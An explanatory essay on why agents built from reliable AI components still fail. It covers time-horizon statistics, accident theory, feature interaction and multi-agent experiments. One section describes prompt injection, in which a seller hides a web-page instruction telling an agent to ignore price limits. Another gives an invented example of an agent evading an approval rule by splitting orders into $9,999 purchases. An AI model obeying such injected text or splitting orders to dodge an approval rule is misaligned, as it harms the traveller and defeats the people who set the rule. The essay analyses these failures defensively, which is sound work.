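(The 80% figure for GPT-5 comes from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post that relays METR's report.) Under a constant hazard, Opus 4.5 would have had an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half, but METR estimated 27 minutes. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), also found this gap in earlier models, with 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons.

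No single ratio deserves much weight. When METR enlarged its task suite in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest (METR, 2026). The upper confidence limit for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was still 2.3 times the central estimate. For Mythos Preview, METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

The method of fitting the curve may also widen the gap. In a March analysis of its own statistics, METR (2026) found that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. These failures flatten the fitted curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6 cut its 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine and almost doubled its 80% horizon, to over two hours. Errors in the human completion times also tend to flatten the curve. Correcting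 for them, with a method that METR regards as very uncertain, moved the 50% horizon to about 7 h 38 min and the 80% horizon to about 1 h 16 min, a ratio of 0.17.

The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two. The 80% horizons of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both lie in that range, where a small change in an agent's success rate can change its horizon greatly.

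### Why the half-life model misses

Measurement problems may explain part of the gap, but a different curve also fits the data. Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's results with the Weibull distribution, which engineers use for parts whose risk of failure changes with age. It adds one number, $k$, to Ord's formula:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

The hazard is constant if $k = 1$ and falls as the task goes on if $k$ is below 1. In both cases, the 80% horizon is $0.32^{1/k}$ of the 50% horizon. Hamilton found $k$ below 1 for every model. Recent models mostly fell between 0.6 and 0.9, while the people who did the same tasks had a $k$ of about 0.37. A $k$ of 0.6 gives a ratio of 0.15, which is much closer to the table than the 0.32 from a constant hazard.

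This result persuaded Ord to give up his assumption of a constant hazard rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he concluded that his model had been too pessimistic about tasks longer than the 50% horizon and too optimistic about shorter ones. Opus 4.5 still puzzled him because the wide gap between its 50% and 80% horizons had led him to expect a value of $k$ near the human one, but Hamilton's estimate was close to those for other agents.

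A falling hazard might mean that agents become less likely to fail as they work. Hamilton leans towards this reading and suggests that success comes from overcoming problems along the way. But METR scores each attempt only as a pass or a fail, so the data do not show when in a run the agent went wrong. The curve compares short tasks with long ones, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same shape.

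Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the rest have one of 20 hours, with a constant hazard within each task. Across the whole set, the agent's 50% horizon is about 1 h 58 min and its 80% horizon is about 21 minutes, a ratio of 0.18, the same as GPT-5's. The hazard appears to fall because nearly all the long tasks the agent completes are those with the 20-hour half-life. Ord noted this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

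METR has some direct evidence of such a mixture. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is around GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This limits how much retrying can improve reliability, because it doesn't help on tasks the model always fails.

Alternatively, the decisive mistakes may tend to come early, and the agent may never repair them. If the rebooking agent misreads the date in the notice, the run may fail however well the agent handles the later steps, but if it reads the notice correctly, those steps may be fairly safe. That pattern would also produce a falling hazard.

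Albayaydh and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same weakness. Their July 2026 synthesis describes a "no-recovery bottleneck", in which an agent commits to a wrong intermediate result and cannot detect or undo it. They argue that this makes success on long tasks fall faster than it would under a constant hazard. That does not follow, because the constant-hazard model already assumes that no failed step is repaired. Success would fall faster only if the risk of a new failure increased with time, for example because old material accumulates in the model's context and distracts it.

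There is some evidence that an agent's risk of failure rises during a run. The synthesis cites work on web agents whose success fell from 40–50% to below 10% when researchers embedded the same task in a longer history of interaction. Because the task stayed the same, this result avoids the mixture problem in METR's data and is better evidence of how length affects an agent. Experiments on multi-agent systems have also measured errors growing as agents pass them on. These results are compatible with METR's data, because the risk may rise during a run even when comparing different tasks makes it appear to fall.

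In data from real work, success also falls more slowly than the half-life model predicts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Under the half-life model, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, which would give only 21% for the longer tasks. In March the rates were 23% and 13%, and the model would give 5% for the longer tasks. A Weibull curve with $k = 0.6$ comes much closer, at about 31% for October and 11% for March.

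The kind of task, however, made a larger difference than this doubling in length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks include longer and more open-ended ones. Models remained weaker where success depended on judgement, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful.

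### What the calculation can establish

By the product rule, a long chain needs very reliable components. For ten independent steps to succeed together 95% of the time, each has to succeed about 99.5% of the time. This is a good reason to measure the whole chain rather than trust a demonstration in which every component looks fairly reliable.

It is much less useful for predicting how often an agent will fail, especially where failures have to be rare. Hamilton's curve fits METR's data about as well as METR's curve does, but according to Ord it gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. We cannot tell from the available tasks which curve is right. Mistakes also matter less in these tasks than in much real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgement that very few of its tasks punish mistakes and that none involves other autonomous agents.

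The calculation also doesn't show that adding components makes an agent less reliable, because the exponent is the number of steps that must succeed, not the number of components. For example, adding a second search tool that the agent uses only when the first is down makes the search step more likely to succeed. METR's horizons don't show the effect of adding components either, because they measure how success changes with the length of the task, not with the design of the agent.

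Whether the monitor in the rebooking agent improves reliability depends on how many failures it catches. Suppose that adding it to the ten-step chain creates a new fault, such as a timeout, that ruins 1% of steps. If the monitor catches 80% of failures, the chain's probability of success still rises from 0.599 to about 0.80. If it catches only 20%, the probability is 0.598, so the designer has added a component, its interfaces and the cost of running it without making the chain more reliable.

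## Why components that each work can fail together

A system of $n$ components has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the rebooking agent's six components form 15 pairs, and adding six more would raise the number to 66. The number of joint states grows much faster. If each component has three operating modes, such as normal, slow and unavailable, six components have $3^6 = 729$ joint states and twelve have $3^{12} = 531{,}441$. At one minute per test, a team could test all 729 in about 12 hours, but testing all 531,441 would take about a year.

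These numbers limit what testing can cover, but they don't predict how often an agent will fail. Most pairs may never interact, and many joint states may be harmless or impossible to reach.

Testers can also cover a lot with few tests. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep-learning systems, describes covering arrays, which are small sets of tests that include every combination of settings for any two factors, or any three or more if the tester can afford it. For twelve components with three modes each, about 15 well-chosen runs can include every pair of modes. This works if most failures need only a few factors to coincide. According to NIST, the US standards institute, one or two parameters caused most failures in a range of software applications, and tests of all four-way to six-way combinations found every fault that exhaustive testing found. Kacker and Kuhn, in *Estimating t-way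 Fault Profile Evolution During Testing*, add that nobody has reported a failure involving more than six variables. (A failure that needs seven would also be unusually hard to find and diagnose.)

The method is harder to apply to learned components, because nobody can list their modes. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, points out that the guarantee depends on how testers divide the inputs into factors. It also cites evidence that activating more of a neural network's neurons during testing doesn't necessarily reveal more defects. Counting modes also leaves out timing, which mattered in the deadlock that stopped NASA's Remote Agent in flight.

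### Perrow's normal accidents

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow tried to identify which systems are prone to unexpected failures. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he singled out two properties. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if it has so little slack that trouble in one part reaches others before anyone can intervene.

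Tight coupling and complex interactions can occur separately. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, gives a dam as an example of a tightly coupled system with simple interactions. A university has complex interactions but is loosely coupled, since someone can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant has both.

At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The staff could easily have handled any one alone. Together, they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. In response, the operators cut back the high-pressure water injection, as their training required, and more than half of the reactor core melted.

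Coupling also depends on conditions outside the system. *Normal Accidents*, a summary of the book of that name by the US health agency AHRQ, describes a tightly coupled process as one that must finish within a certain time once it has started. If the airline holds a fare for 24 hours, the traveller has time to notice that the rebooking agent chose the wrong day. If payment is immediate and non-refundable, the same error costs the traveller the price of a ticket, even though the agent's components and links are the same in both cases.

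Perrow concluded that extra warnings and safeguards can create new kinds of accident, because they add complexity. For example, in 1966 engineers had fitted the Fermi reactor in Michigan with a piece of zirconium as an extra safety feature, but it broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) describes a NASA experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software. All the software problems in its flight tests came from the system that managed the redundancy, while the simpler control software worked perfectly.

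In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) accept that redundancy can backfire but think Perrow is too pessimistic, because redundancy is the only engineering remedy he considers. Designers can also remove a hazard, loosen the coupling or make connectors that fit only the right socket, and these measures often make a system simpler. Designers can even limit the damage from an accident without foreseeing its cause, as they do when they equip a ship with lifeboats.

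Another reply came from researchers on high-reliability organisations, who studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other hazardous operations with few accidents. They credited training, learning from near misses, shared safety goals, redundancy, and letting front-line staff act. Dulac and colleagues answer that these systems were not complex and tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors with limited handoffs and keeps aircraft far apart, so controllers have time to correct a mistake. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared both theories with accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system and also judged the high-reliability theory inadequate. Neither criticism is neutral, since Sagan was extending Perrow's theory and Dulac's colleague Leveson has a rival theory. But if the critics are right about air traffic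 control, its record is evidence that loosening coupling helps prevent accidents.

The disagreement also shows how hard Perrow's categories are to measure, since two groups of specialists disagreed about how tightly coupled the same air traffic system was. Even the distinction between a failed part and a failed interaction is uncertain because, as *Perrow's 'System Accidents'* notes, one can count the interface as a part. The theory predicts that accidents are inevitable but rare, so a long safe record is only weak evidence against it.

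According to *Accidents, Normal*, Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez were not true system accidents, because people made large and avoidable mistakes in each. These disasters therefore support the theory less than one might expect. *Accidents, Normal* also says that investigators who find two suspicious conditions at a plant after an accident tend to blame them without checking plants that had the same conditions and no accident. The theory explains how small failures can combine, but it can't be used to calculate how often a particular agent will fail.

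### Accidents as a loss of control

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, studies safety by identifying the limits a system must stay within and what keeps it there. In her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), accidents come from inadequate control, and a broken part is only one possible cause of that. A controller, which may be a person or software, issues commands based on its model of the process it controls and updates that model from feedback. Suppose the pressure in a tank must never exceed some value. The controller can let the pressure rise too high by issuing a wrong command, or a correct one too late, often because its model no longer matches the tank.

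Leveson's main example is a chemical reactor in England. Its programmers had instructions to make the computer sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if any fault occurred. A gearbox signalled low oil just after catalyst had entered the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and held the water at its low rate. The reactor overheated, and its contents escaped through the relief valve into the atmosphere. Every component had met its specification, so more reliable components would not have prevented the accident.

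Leveson therefore separates safety from reliability, which she uses to mean only that a component meets its specification. An engineer can measure how reliably a valve opens, but cannot tell whether it is safe without knowing what it is connected to.

A component's specification can also become outdated. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) analyses the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. During a restart, the catalyst reacted with a liquid that the operators were using to warm the reactor, and the pressure rose. An automatic system closed the line to the gas flare to keep liquid out, as designed, but this also trapped the gas. Tests had shown that the catalyst did not react with the liquid, but nobody repeated them after the catalyst's composition changed.

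One limit on the rebooking agent might be that it charges the card at most once per trip. An analyst using STAMP would ask which component enforces this limit and what information that component has when it does. If the executor retries whenever a receipt is missing, and no component checks with the airline first, the analyst can find the gap before anything fails.

The evidence that this approach finds more hazards is still thin. Leveson acknowledges that there are very few scientific comparisons between STPA, the hazard analysis based on STAMP, and older methods. The one she considers most useful concerned a fertiliser plant, where an expert team using an established method, HAZOP, recommended 436 actions but missed a requirement for closing a valve that contributed to a hydrogen fire. The omission is significant, but the example covers only one plant and was chosen by Leveson, who developed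 STPA. It is also easy to describe almost any accident as inadequate control once the cause is known, so an analysis should be judged by the hazards it finds beforehand.

### Feature interaction in telephone software

Telephone engineers encountered the same problem in software whose parts were each simple. From the 1960s, computer-controlled switches let telephone companies add features such as call forwarding. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) defines a feature interaction as any way features modify or influence one another in determining what the whole system does.

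Suppose Bob forwards his calls to Carol, who has turned on Do Not Disturb. Alice calls Bob, and Carol's phone rings anyway, because Do Not Disturb does not apply to forwarded calls. The forwarding feature may also replace Alice's number with Bob's, since Bob is responsible for that part of the call. In that case, the call gets through even if Carol has blocked Alice. Each feature follows a defensible rule, but together the features let through a call that Carol tried to avoid.

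Retries can also block each other. In another of Zave's examples, Alice and Bob each use a feature that waits until both lines are free and then connects them. Both copies start at about the same moment, find a line busy and try again after the same delay. They can keep failing even though both phones are idle between attempts. Two software agents that try to access the same record and retry on the same schedule could get stuck in the same way.

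Such interactions can be common. *Making a Simple Interface Complex* (Griffeth, 1996) examined eight common telephone features and found that 20 of the 28 possible pairs had specified interactions, 37 in all. All eight features changed the same basic service and shared the telephone's few signals. For example, a brief press of the switch hook could start a new call, add someone to a call, switch between callers or drop the last person added. The components of a language-model agent may also share a channel if their outputs all enter the model's context.

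Griffeth's figure is not a failure rate, because "specified" means engineers had already decided what should happen, often by turning one feature off. Zave also stresses that some interactions are helpful. Voicemail and call forwarding can both respond to a busy line, and a priority rule ensures that only one does. Similarly, a monitor that blocks a wrong payment interacts with the executor as the designer intended.

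### Entanglement in machine-learning systems

Machine learning creates dependencies that don't appear in any rule. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google called this entanglement and summarised it as "changing anything changes everything". A model that uses inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ learns how much weight to give each input based on all the others. If $x_1$ changes, retraining the model may also change the weights on the other inputs.

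Suppose the rebooking agent ranks flights with a model that uses each airline's punctuality score and the length of the connection. Engineers retrain the model on better punctuality data, and it now relies more on punctuality and less on connection length. Its rankings improve overall, but they may get worse for airlines with no punctuality score, even though their data has not changed.

Correcting a component can also make the whole system worse. Suppose the search tool understates the length of every journey by 15 minutes, and the ranking model has learned to compensate by adding 15. When an engineer fixes the tool, the model keeps adding 15 minutes to times that are now correct and rejects some flights that would arrive before the deadline. A test of the search tool alone would show only an improvement.

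Sculley and colleagues based their slogan, "changing anything changes everything", on engineering experience, not on experiments that measured how often changes cause harm. Many changes have negligible effects, but engineers can't rule out an effect by inspecting the code. In ordinary software, adding a function that nothing calls doesn't change how the rest of the program behaves. But adding a tool to a language-model agent usually adds a description of it to the model's context, where it can affect unrelated decisions.

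### Proving that components work together

Computer scientists can sometimes prove that a combination of components will work without examining its joint states. In assume-guarantee reasoning, each component comes with a promise about its output that holds whenever its input meets stated assumptions. For two components $M_1$ and $M_2$, the basic rule is

$$\frac{\langle A \rangle\, M_1\, \langle G_1 \rangle \qquad \langle G_1 \rangle\, M_2\, \langle G_2 \rangle}{\langle A \rangle\, M_1 \parallel M_2\, \langle G_2 \rangle}$$

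The premises on the top line are that $M_1$ guarantees $G_1$ whenever $A$ holds, and that $M_2$ guarantees $G_2$ whenever $G_1$ holds. The conclusion on the bottom line is that $M_1$ and $M_2$ together guarantee $G_2$ whenever $A$ holds.

Attempting such a proof would have exposed the time-zone error that made the traveller miss the start of the call. The planner can guarantee an arrival before the deadline only if both times use the same zone. Neither memory nor the search tool guarantees this, so the proof would fail there and the designer would see what is missing. A proof would also fail for the English reactor, because leaving the controls alone after a fault does not guarantee that the reactor will stay cool.

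Components that depend on each other in a loop need more careful reasoning. The planner's guarantee may depend on memory being correct, while memory depends on what the planner wrote earlier, so assuming each guarantee to prove the other would be circular. One solution is to show that every guarantee holds at the start, and that if all of them have held so far, each will hold at the next step. The guarantees then hold at every step by induction.

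This method is harder to apply to learned components because they meet their guarantees only with some probability. If component $i$ violates its guarantee with probability at most $\varepsilon_i$ when its assumptions hold, the probability that at least one guarantee in the chain fails is at most the sum of the $\varepsilon_i$. This bound doesn't require failures to be independent, but it is loose. For the ten-step rebooking chain, it shows only that the probability of failure is at most 50%.

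Even that bound depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose a planner handles 95% of test itineraries correctly and fails on the 5% that cross the International Date Line. If an airline that flies only across the Pacific adopts it, the search tool may send the planner nothing but those itineraries. The failure rate would then rise from 5% to 100%, even though every input is valid.

Often nobody can fully specify the valid inputs. A designer can require dates in a certain format but cannot list every cancellation notice that a language model will read correctly. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, note that a small change in wording or spelling can dramatically alter the performance of an agent built on a language model. A proof therefore cannot safely assume that the model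 will correctly read every notice written in clear English.

Engineers can still prove properties that hold even when the model is wrong. If the payment tool rejects every fare above €300 unless the traveller has approved it, and no other component can record an approval, the planner cannot break the limit. This does not prove that the planner will choose a suitable flight.

### When data become instructions

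A system can also fail because its design assumes that a component will treat the text it receives as data. In an attack called prompt injection, a dishonest seller might hide an instruction on a web page for any AI system to ignore price limits and buy a particular ticket. If the rebooking agent's search tool opens the page, it returns an accurate copy, and the harness adds that copy to the model's context, as designed. The model processes the traveller's request, the designer's rules and the seller's instruction as one sequence of text, and may act on the instruction as if the traveller had written it.

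Telephone features had a harmless version of the problem. Zave describes a traveller who uses a credit-card calling service to reach voicemail and presses the # key, a command in many voicemail systems. The calling service instead treats the key as a command to end the call and start another. Telephone engineers could list the keys that might act as commands, whereas almost any sentence might act as one in a language-model agent. The model has no firm internal boundary between instructions and data, although developers can design the surrounding software to keep them apart.

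Memory can make the origin of text harder to trace. If the agent saves the seller's sentence in its notes without recording its source, the planner may later treat it as an instruction from the traveller. The memory store has worked correctly, since it returned exactly what it received.

A success rate measured on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to this risk, because an attacker can choose inputs and keep trying until one works.

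### Safe agents in an unsafe collection

When several agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input, so all these problems can occur between agents as well as within them. Reid and colleagues argue that agents that are each safe alone may not be safe together, even if one organisation controls them all. Errors can cascade from agent to agent, and messages can lose or change their meaning. Agents built on similar models may share blind spots, or they may reinforce one another's mistakes by agreeing too readily. Agents may also misjudge what others know or intend, or pursue conflicting goals.

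In one example, an agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is no longer about to fail but cannot yet carry a full load. An agent that writes public announcements takes the word to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use electricity normally. Demand surges and causes a second blackout. In another example, one agent tries to keep products in stock while a second tries to save cash by delaying purchases. When the second starts requiring approval for orders above $10,000, the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999.

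Reid and colleagues invented these examples, which show how a collection could fail but not how often collections do. In *Looking Forward*, Xing and Lin (2025) make a similar claim about agents that each behave as intended, also without data. One real case is enough to support the claim that safe parts can form an unsafe whole, and the English reactor is such a case for conventional components.

The stock-keeping agent may not have been safe to begin with, because it evaded an approval rule. Testing that agent alone might never have revealed the evasion, since the rule came from the other agent. Safety test results, like guarantees, hold only under certain assumptions about an agent's surroundings, which include other agents. Reid and colleagues recommend re-testing any agent after a software update. By the same reasoning, the agents that receive its messages need re-testing too, because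 their earlier tests relied on its old behaviour.

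## Experiments that change the number and arrangement of components

Theory can explain how components that work individually fail when combined, but measuring how much their arrangement matters requires experiments. Researchers could, for example, run the rebooking agent as a single agent and then as a planner, a buyer and a checker that exchange messages. They can also remove one component at a time, or change what the harness passes between steps.

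### One agent against several

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), by a team from Google and MIT, reports the broadest comparison. It covers 260 configurations, which combine nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with six sets of tasks and five architectures. All the architectures had the same tools and prompts. The multi-agent versions generally had three working agents, and some also had an orchestrator.

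| Architecture | How the agents are connected | Mean success | Mean turns per task | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | No other agents | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | Each works alone, and an aggregator joins the answers | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | All debate with one another over several rounds | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
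| Hybrid | An orchestrator, plus some messages between agents | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

Averaged over all the tasks, three of the four multi-agent designs did about as well as a single agent, but results varied widely between tasks. All four designs beat the single agent on a set of financial analysis questions, where single agents succeeded 34.9% of the time and centralised teams 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. All four did worse than the single agent on PlanCraft, where the agent has to make items in Minecraft through a correct sequence of steps. Single agents succeeded 56.8% of the time on PlanCraft and independent teams 17.0%, a relative loss of 70.0%.

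The agents' records suggest why. In the financial tasks, one agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third studied the effects on operations. In PlanCraft, a single agent made a diorite wall in three turns: it looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team split the recipe lookup, the inventory check and the crafting among three agents, although the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. By the same logic, three agents could usefully search three airlines at once for the stranded traveller, but dividing the payment step among them would only add messages.

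The poor result for independent teams is weak evidence about how well voting works. Their aggregator put the answers together without comparing them or taking a majority, so it could not reject a wrong one.

Kim and colleagues also tried to equalise computing effort, but they seem to have matched it only loosely. They report the same average number of reasoning tokens for every architecture (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Yet centralised teams had nearly the same success rate as single agents and only about a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, so the teams must have used about three times as many tokens overall.

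A team's advantage can disappear when computation is matched more strictly. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave a single agent and five multi-agent designs the same number of thinking tokens, and compared them on questions that require several linked facts. The single agent matched or beat the teams in all three model families, unless something impaired its use of the text in its context. The paper concludes that extra computation and differences in context explain many of the gains that other researchers credit to teamwork.

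In some cases, however, a team of agents makes better use of extra computation. *WybeCoder* (2026) tested agents that write programs and prove them correct. When the agents worked in sequence, starting a new attempt was more effective than continuing one beyond about 22 model calls. When a multi-agent system divided the proof into subgoals, extra calls on the same attempt remained worthwhile up to about 1,200. A plausible explanation is the same as for Simon's safe. If the system can verify each subgoal separately, it can keep the finished ones when another fails.

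A single agent can also take over a team's specialised procedures. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) turned the members of a team into a library of skills for one agent. That agent performed nearly as well as the team and used far fewer tokens. It became worse at choosing a skill as the library grew, mainly because some skills were easy to confuse. A rebooking agent might therefore have more trouble choosing between two similar skills, "change flight" and "rebook flight", than among ten clearly different ones.

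### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts success from the model's capability, the number of tools and agents, and measures of coordination. One term gives the effect of adding agents (0.040), and another reduces that effect as the single agent's success rate rises (−0.236). The two terms cancel when the single agent's success rate is $0.040/0.236 \approx 0.17$ in standardised units, which the researchers convert to about 45%. The resulting rule is to consider adding agents when one agent succeeds less than 45% of the time, and to expect little or negative return from adding them above that. When tested on two programming benchmarks, the rule predicted the direction of the difference in 15 of 16 comparisons.

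The threshold is less certain than this record suggests. The 0.040 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so it could be positive or negative. The −0.236 is no longer statistically significant when the analysis accounts for similarity among results from the same benchmark. The check used only 20 tasks per comparison and took the best of four multi-agent designs, which made a team more likely to beat the single agent by chance. In five of the 15 correct predictions, the team and the single agent differed by just one task.

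Luck can also create the pattern that the rule describes. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, point out that an agent with an unlucky low score will probably seem to gain from any change, because the score it is compared with was too low. Let $\beta$ be the true effect of single-agent capability on the gain from a team, and let $\lambda$ be the share of the variation in single-agent scores that reflects capability. With enough data, a line fitted to the gains and the single-agent scores will have the slope

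$$\lambda\beta - (1-\lambda)$$

Even if capability has no effect on the gain ($\beta = 0$), the slope is −0.2 when a fifth of the variation is luck. Yang and Shi avoided this bias by measuring each model's capability on other kinds of task. They estimated a slope of −0.41 with a confidence interval from −1.51 to 0.68, so their experiment could neither confirm nor rule out the effect.

The full equation has a cross-validated $R^2$ of 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation in success among configurations left out of the fitting. A simpler equation with only model capability, tools and number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination add very little. Kim and colleagues report that the full equation predicts the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations. But when they tested it on three newer models in a web-browsing task, it wrongly predicted for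 each one that the hybrid design would be best.

### What error amplification measures

The figure of 17.2 for independent teams is an estimate, based on the tokens in the agents' records, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. It does not mean that these teams fail 17 times as often as a single agent. Independent teams failed 63% of the tasks, about 1.2 times as many as the 53% that single agents failed.

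Kim and colleagues calculated one error amplification figure for each architecture and applied it to all six benchmarks. Their analysis therefore can't show whether errors spread further in some kinds of task than in others, or separate the effect of spreading errors from that of the other differences between the five architectures. In the regression, neither error amplification nor its combination with the number of tools was a significant predictor of success. Its combination with the single agent's success rate had a p-value of 0.022, but was not significant after correction for testing 19 coefficients.

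The study's counts of different errors, which build on a taxonomy of multi-agent failures called MAST, are easier to interpret. Agents working alone left out necessary earlier information at rates of about 16% to 25%, compared with 8.3% under central coordination. Coordination failures, such as one agent misinterpreting another's message, can occur only with multiple agents. Their rate was 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones. An orchestrator can therefore prevent one kind of error while its connections introduce another, and the balance between the two depends on how the agents are arranged.

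### A customer-service team with a faulty interface

Yang and Shi's main experiment resembled the rebooking example. They used τ²-bench, which tests agents on serving simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They compared a single agent with a team of agents built from the same model, consisting of an orchestrator that spoke to the customer, a database agent that used the tools and an adviser on company policy. In 13 comparisons that passed basic technical checks, the team did worse than the single agent 12 times and about equally well once. Across the 12 comparisons in the main analysis, the team scored an average of 28 percentage points lower. Two of the single agents scored clearly below the 45% threshold, where the rule predicts that a team will help, but the teams scored 13 and 22 points lower.

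The team had a serious interface fault. Its orchestrator planned without seeing the tools' schemas, which list each tool's name and the information it requires. The database agent received orders to change records and carried out only 25% of them exactly as written. It had to correct another 13% that named a nonexistent tool and 19% that gave the required information under the wrong names, and it refused or diverted 41%.

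Yang and Shi had committed in advance to a 90% standard and to repairing a team that missed it. They later gave the orchestrator the tool descriptions. In a small trial after that change, 13 of 18 orders went through as written, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment.

Many teams also ran out of tokens. Each team's limit was four times the 75th percentile of the single agent's token use on the same kind of task. With the model Gemini 3 Flash, success on telephone support fell from 91.3% for the single agent to 10.7% for the team, which reached its limit in 68% of conversations. Without the limit, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times the typical number of tokens. Yang and Shi also found no measurable reduction in improper changes to customers' records, which the policy adviser and the separate database agent should have prevented.

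The experiment is good evidence that dividing a competent agent can make it much less reliable. It is weaker evidence against teams in general, because nobody knows how much of the 28-point difference would remain if the interface were repaired.

### Average success and run-to-run consistency

A team of agents might solve more tasks on average but solve different ones in each run. Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this by running 89 programming and system-administration tasks repeatedly with one, three, five and seven agents. The three-agent version had a solver, a tester who could send the work back and a summariser. The larger versions added roles such as exploring the system first and approving the result. The last column gives the percentage of tasks solved in every run, out of those solved at least once.

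| Model | Agents | Mean success | Solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 1 | 29.6% | 42% |
| GPT-5-mini | 3 | 34.1% | 46% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5 | 34.8% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 7 | 31.5% | 46% |
| GPT-5-nano | 1 | 9.7% | 11% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3 | 9.0% | 11% |
| GPT-5-nano | 5 | 10.5% | 5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 7 | 10.5% | 5% |

With GPT-5-mini, average success rose by about five points as the number of agents increased from one to five, then fell with seven. Consistency showed no steady trend. The weaker GPT-5-nano gained almost nothing from extra agents.

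The five-agent version had low consistency partly because the researchers ran it five times, while other versions had as few as three runs, and succeeding every time is less likely over more runs. With an 80% chance of success per run, the probability of succeeding every time is 51% over three runs and 33% over five.

With GPT-5-mini, the single agent solved 38 tasks at least once, the five-agent team 47 and the seven-agent team 39. Multiplying these counts by the percentages in the table gives about 16, 17 and 18 tasks solved in every run. The five-agent team was ahead of the single agent by nine tasks on the first count but by only about one on the second, though its two extra runs affect both comparisons.

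The records suggest that the added checkers did little checking. In the three-agent version with GPT-5-mini, the tester sent nothing back in 72% of attempts. In the five-agent version, the approver sent work back in only 19 of 257 attempts. Sander and colleagues suspect that later agents accept the earlier agents' interpretation of the task, so if the tester agrees with a wrong interpretation, the approver has little reason to question it. They did not test this explanation.

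Time limits explain part of the decline with seven agents. The average number of timeouts with GPT-5-mini rose from 3.3 for the single agent to 50 for the seven-agent team. A longer time limit might have raised the team's score, but an agent that takes too long has still failed a traveller at the airport.

### What the harness carries from one step to the next

A much larger effect came from changing one agent's harness without adding any agents. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the agent has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by the organisation that runs the test, reports results for the same model in two harnesses. The best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. (The score compares the number of actions the agent needs with the number people need, so it isn't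 the percentage of games won.)

These two scores come from different reasoning settings, but the gap remains when the settings match. The scores were 62.7% and 98.6% at the highest setting, and 35.2% and 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none". The Provider Adapter was also cheaper, and about 3.7 times faster on the games that both versions solved.

The harnesses differ in what they keep from one move to the next. The Standard harness keeps notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and shortens long conversations by compaction, which replaces older material with a condensed version. In the rebooking example, the agent might write "Madrid connection possible" without recording why it had ruled out the direct flights. An agent that kept only this note might have to work that out again at the next step.

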